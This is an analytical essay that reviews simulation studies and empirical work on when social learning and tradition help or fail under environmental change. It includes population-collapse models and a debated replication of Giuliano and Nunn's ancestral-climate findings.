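In *Social learning and memory*, Ammar, Fogarty and Kandler (2023) questioned another common assumption, that people can know only one way of doing things at a time. They simulated 200 individuals in an environment that switched between two states. A behaviour that worked well in one state was nearly useless in the other. Individuals could see which state they were in, and children inherited everything their parents knew.

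When individuals could remember only one behaviour, more frequent change led to less social learning, which is the standard result. When they remembered everything, the frequency of change made almost no difference. When they could also forget, and mostly forgot what they seldom used, social learning instead increased as the environment became less stable, and then stayed high.

The reversal depends on old conditions coming back. In the least stable simulations, the environment switched about every five steps, or some 40 times in an average lifetime, so knowledge of the other state soon became useful again. At the slowest rate of change above zero, it switched about once every 50 lifetimes on average. Knowledge of the other state would then go unused for generations, and these individuals forget rarely used knowledge first. A town can keep its drought customs alive if droughts come every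 decade, but probably not if they come every thousand years. Memory helps even less with an unprecedented shock, such as a new technology.

### Frequency and size

Most of these models vary how often the environment changes but not by how much. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (Kozielska and Weissing, 2024) varies both. Its simulated animals use a small neural network to predict the quality of food from a cue such as its colour. The cue that signals the best food shifts every generation, every ten generations or every hundred, by 0.1, 0.25 or 0.4 units. Food with the cue that used to be best keeps 92 per cent of its quality after the smallest shift, but only 28 per cent after the largest.

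The design compares drift with shocks of similar variance. A shift of 0.1 every generation has a variance of 0.01 per generation. Shifts of 0.25 and 0.4 every ten generations have variances of about 0.006 and 0.016 per generation.

Learning was less likely to evolve when the environment was nearly constant, because inherited behaviour was good enough. Once it had evolved, neither the frequency nor the size of the shifts made much difference to how long the animals spent learning or how fast they learned. Lifespan mattered more, and short-lived animals learned in fewer but larger steps. The finding is of little use for understanding how to react to a surprise, because no animal had to decide whether its knowledge was out of date. The environment never changed during an animal's life, and all learning took place at the start.

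*A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning* (Chisausky, Daras and colleagues, 2025) added two kinds of social learning to this model. In *social guidance*, an older animal points out a food and the learner tries it. In *social instruction*, the learner adopts the older animal's opinion of the food without tasting it. The results broadly matched the standard pattern, with inborn behaviour evolving in static environments, individual learning in highly variable ones, and a mixture of individual and social learning in between. But the outcome depended strongly on the kind of social learning, and simulations with identical settings sometimes ended with different strategies. If the same is true of human societies, their attitudes to tradition need not match their environments closely.

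### Collapse after a long calm

In *The evolution of conformist social learning can cause population collapse*, Whitehead and Richerson (2009) studied environments with red noise, where most variation happens over long time-scales. They describe this variation as concentrated in relatively large and rare excursions. White noise varies equally over all time-scales. An earlier paper, *Learning, climate and the evolution of cultural capacity*, simulated 15 learning strategies and found that white noise favoured individual learning and red noise favoured social learning.

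In Rogers's model, individual learners never disappear as long as the environment changes often enough and the effort of learning does not reduce their fitness too much. When copying becomes too common, copied information goes out of date and individual learners do better again. During a long stable period, however, copied behaviour stays correct. Individual learners then spend effort on information that others get by copying, so they leave fewer descendants and may eventually disappear. If the environment changes after that, people can copy only others whose behaviour is also out of date, and the population shrinks or dies out.

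By a rough calculation, if individual learners make up 20 per cent of a population of 1,000 and have 5 per cent fewer children than copiers while the environment stays calm, their number falls to one after about 108 generations. In a population of a million, this takes about 240 generations. Whitehead and Richerson likewise found that social learning was less likely to take over completely in large populations. It was also less likely to do so when individual learning was only a small disadvantage, when the environment was more variable, and when people copied their parents or did not favour the majority.

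Once everyone was a social learner, the population usually died out unless people preferred to copy those who were doing well. After the environment changes, a few people may happen to behave in a way that suits the new conditions. Copying successful people spreads this behaviour, while copying the majority suppresses it.

The danger comes from calm periods, which red noise does not guarantee. Processes A and B divide their variation between short and long time-scales in the same way, but only B has years without movement. Under steady drift, copied behaviour would always be slightly wrong, which would give individual learners a small, constant advantage to set against the disadvantages of learning for themselves.

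*Conformists may kill civilizations* (Jones, 2009), a news report on the study, gives as possible historical examples the Maya and the Norse settlers of Greenland, who supposedly went on living much as they had in Scandinavia. The Greenland example is doubtful because the settlers changed their diet a great deal and their settlements still failed. In 1999 Jette Arneborg and colleagues analysed carbon in Norse bones and found a shift from mostly land-based food to mostly seafood. The biologist Luke Rendell finds the mechanism plausible but told Jones that there were too few data on how people learn for such models to be tested.

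Learning strategies in the model are also inherited, so they change over many generations. A human society could recover individual learning much faster, because people can start asking questions when their customs stop working. It could also lose that learning faster, for example if a government closes its statistics office after ten stable years.

### Ancestral climate and tradition

If unstable environments make tradition less useful, people whose ancestors lived in them should value it less today. Giuliano and Nunn tested this with reconstructed temperatures from the years 500 to 1900. They averaged the temperatures within each of the period's seventy 20-year generations and used the standard deviation of these averages to measure climatic instability. They then matched the present-day descendants of each ethnic group to the climate of the group's traditional homeland.

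The World Values Survey asks people how much they resemble someone to whom tradition is important, on a scale from 1 to 6. Across 74 countries, one standard deviation more instability was associated with an average answer 0.20 points lower, or 0.36 of the standard deviation across countries. This comparison controlled for income, distance from the equator and earlier economic and political development. Giuliano and Nunn also compared about 112,000 people from different ethnic groups within the same countries and found a difference of 0.08 points, or about 0.05 of the standard deviation across individuals. Both differences are modest. They are closer in points than in standard deviations, since the difference within countries is more than a third of the difference between countries when both are measured in points.

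Customs also seemed to persist less where the ancestral climate had been unstable. In the country with the most stable ancestral climate, a 10-percentage-point difference in women's employment in 1970 predicted a 6.6-point difference in 2012, but it predicted almost none in the country with the least stable one.

The measure of instability ignores the order of the generations. Thirty-five warm generations followed by thirty-five cool ones would get the same score as seventy that alternated between warm and cool, although a generation's climate differs from its parents' only once in the first history and 69 times in the second. The model's prediction is about this difference between parents and children, so the study cannot show whether drift or shocks weaken tradition. It may also classify a place with slow, lasting change as highly unstable. Neighbouring countries share both climate and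 cultural history, so the 74 countries provide less evidence than 74 independent cases would.

In a replication titled *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) compared the original article's descriptions of its analyses of individuals with the computer code. They reported 26 mistakes, of which they could correct 14. After the corrections, 9 of 17 main estimates were no longer distinguishable from zero. These estimates concerned whether immigrants' descendants married within their group or spoke its language, and whether Indigenous Americans spoke their own group's language. The replication did not re-estimate the survey results on tradition.

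Giuliano and Nunn (2024) reply to an earlier draft of the replication in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*. They defend their tables as correct and call the proposed changes alternative choices of sample. Much of the dispute is about Americans who live outside identified metropolitan areas. The original analysis treats them all as living in one location, while the replicators leave many of them out. Giuliano and Nunn object that leaving them out makes the sample unrepresentative, and show that the immigrant results hold if each state's rural areas count as a separate location. They concede that some estimates for Indigenous Americans weaken considerably when the sample is restricted to urban areas, which reduces the number of ethnic groups from 83 to 30.

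The objection to dropping rural people from the sample is reasonable, especially for Indigenous groups. Still, results that depend so much on who is sampled only weakly support a general theory. The link between ancestral climate and people's stated views on tradition has held up better, partly because nobody has tested it with the same corrections.

### When people are part of each other's environment

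Many social values depend on what other people think and do, unlike the weather or whether a food is nutritious or poisonous. *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning* points out that each way of copying others shapes the social environment of the people who use it. If neighbours punish brown lawns, keeping a green one is partly a correct response to present conditions, even in a drought.

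A small change to the simple tracker shows how much this matters. Let X be the set of values that would be best if only outside conditions counted, and let s be the weight of other people's values in determining what is best for each person:

E = (1 − s) × X + s × V

With a learning rate of w, people now close w × (1 − s) of the gap between V and X each year. If w is 0.1 and s is 0.8, that is 2 per cent. After a jump in outside conditions, society takes 34 years to close half the gap, compared with 7 years if other people's values did not matter.

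The change is also harder to notice. Just after a jump of 1 in X, each person is only 0.2 from their own optimum and loses about 8 per cent of their utility, compared with 86 per cent if only outside conditions mattered. So even careful individual learners have little reason to change on their own. If social pressure is strong enough to create several stable states, a group may not move at all until it reaches a tipping point.

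The effect of a long calm probably applies to values too, because it requires only that checking takes effort and brings no visible benefit. Whitehead's remedy of encouraging individual learning and innovation applies less well. It would help a town discover that its reservoir is running dry, but it would have helped Chinese parents much less with footbinding, because no family could safely give up the practice alone.
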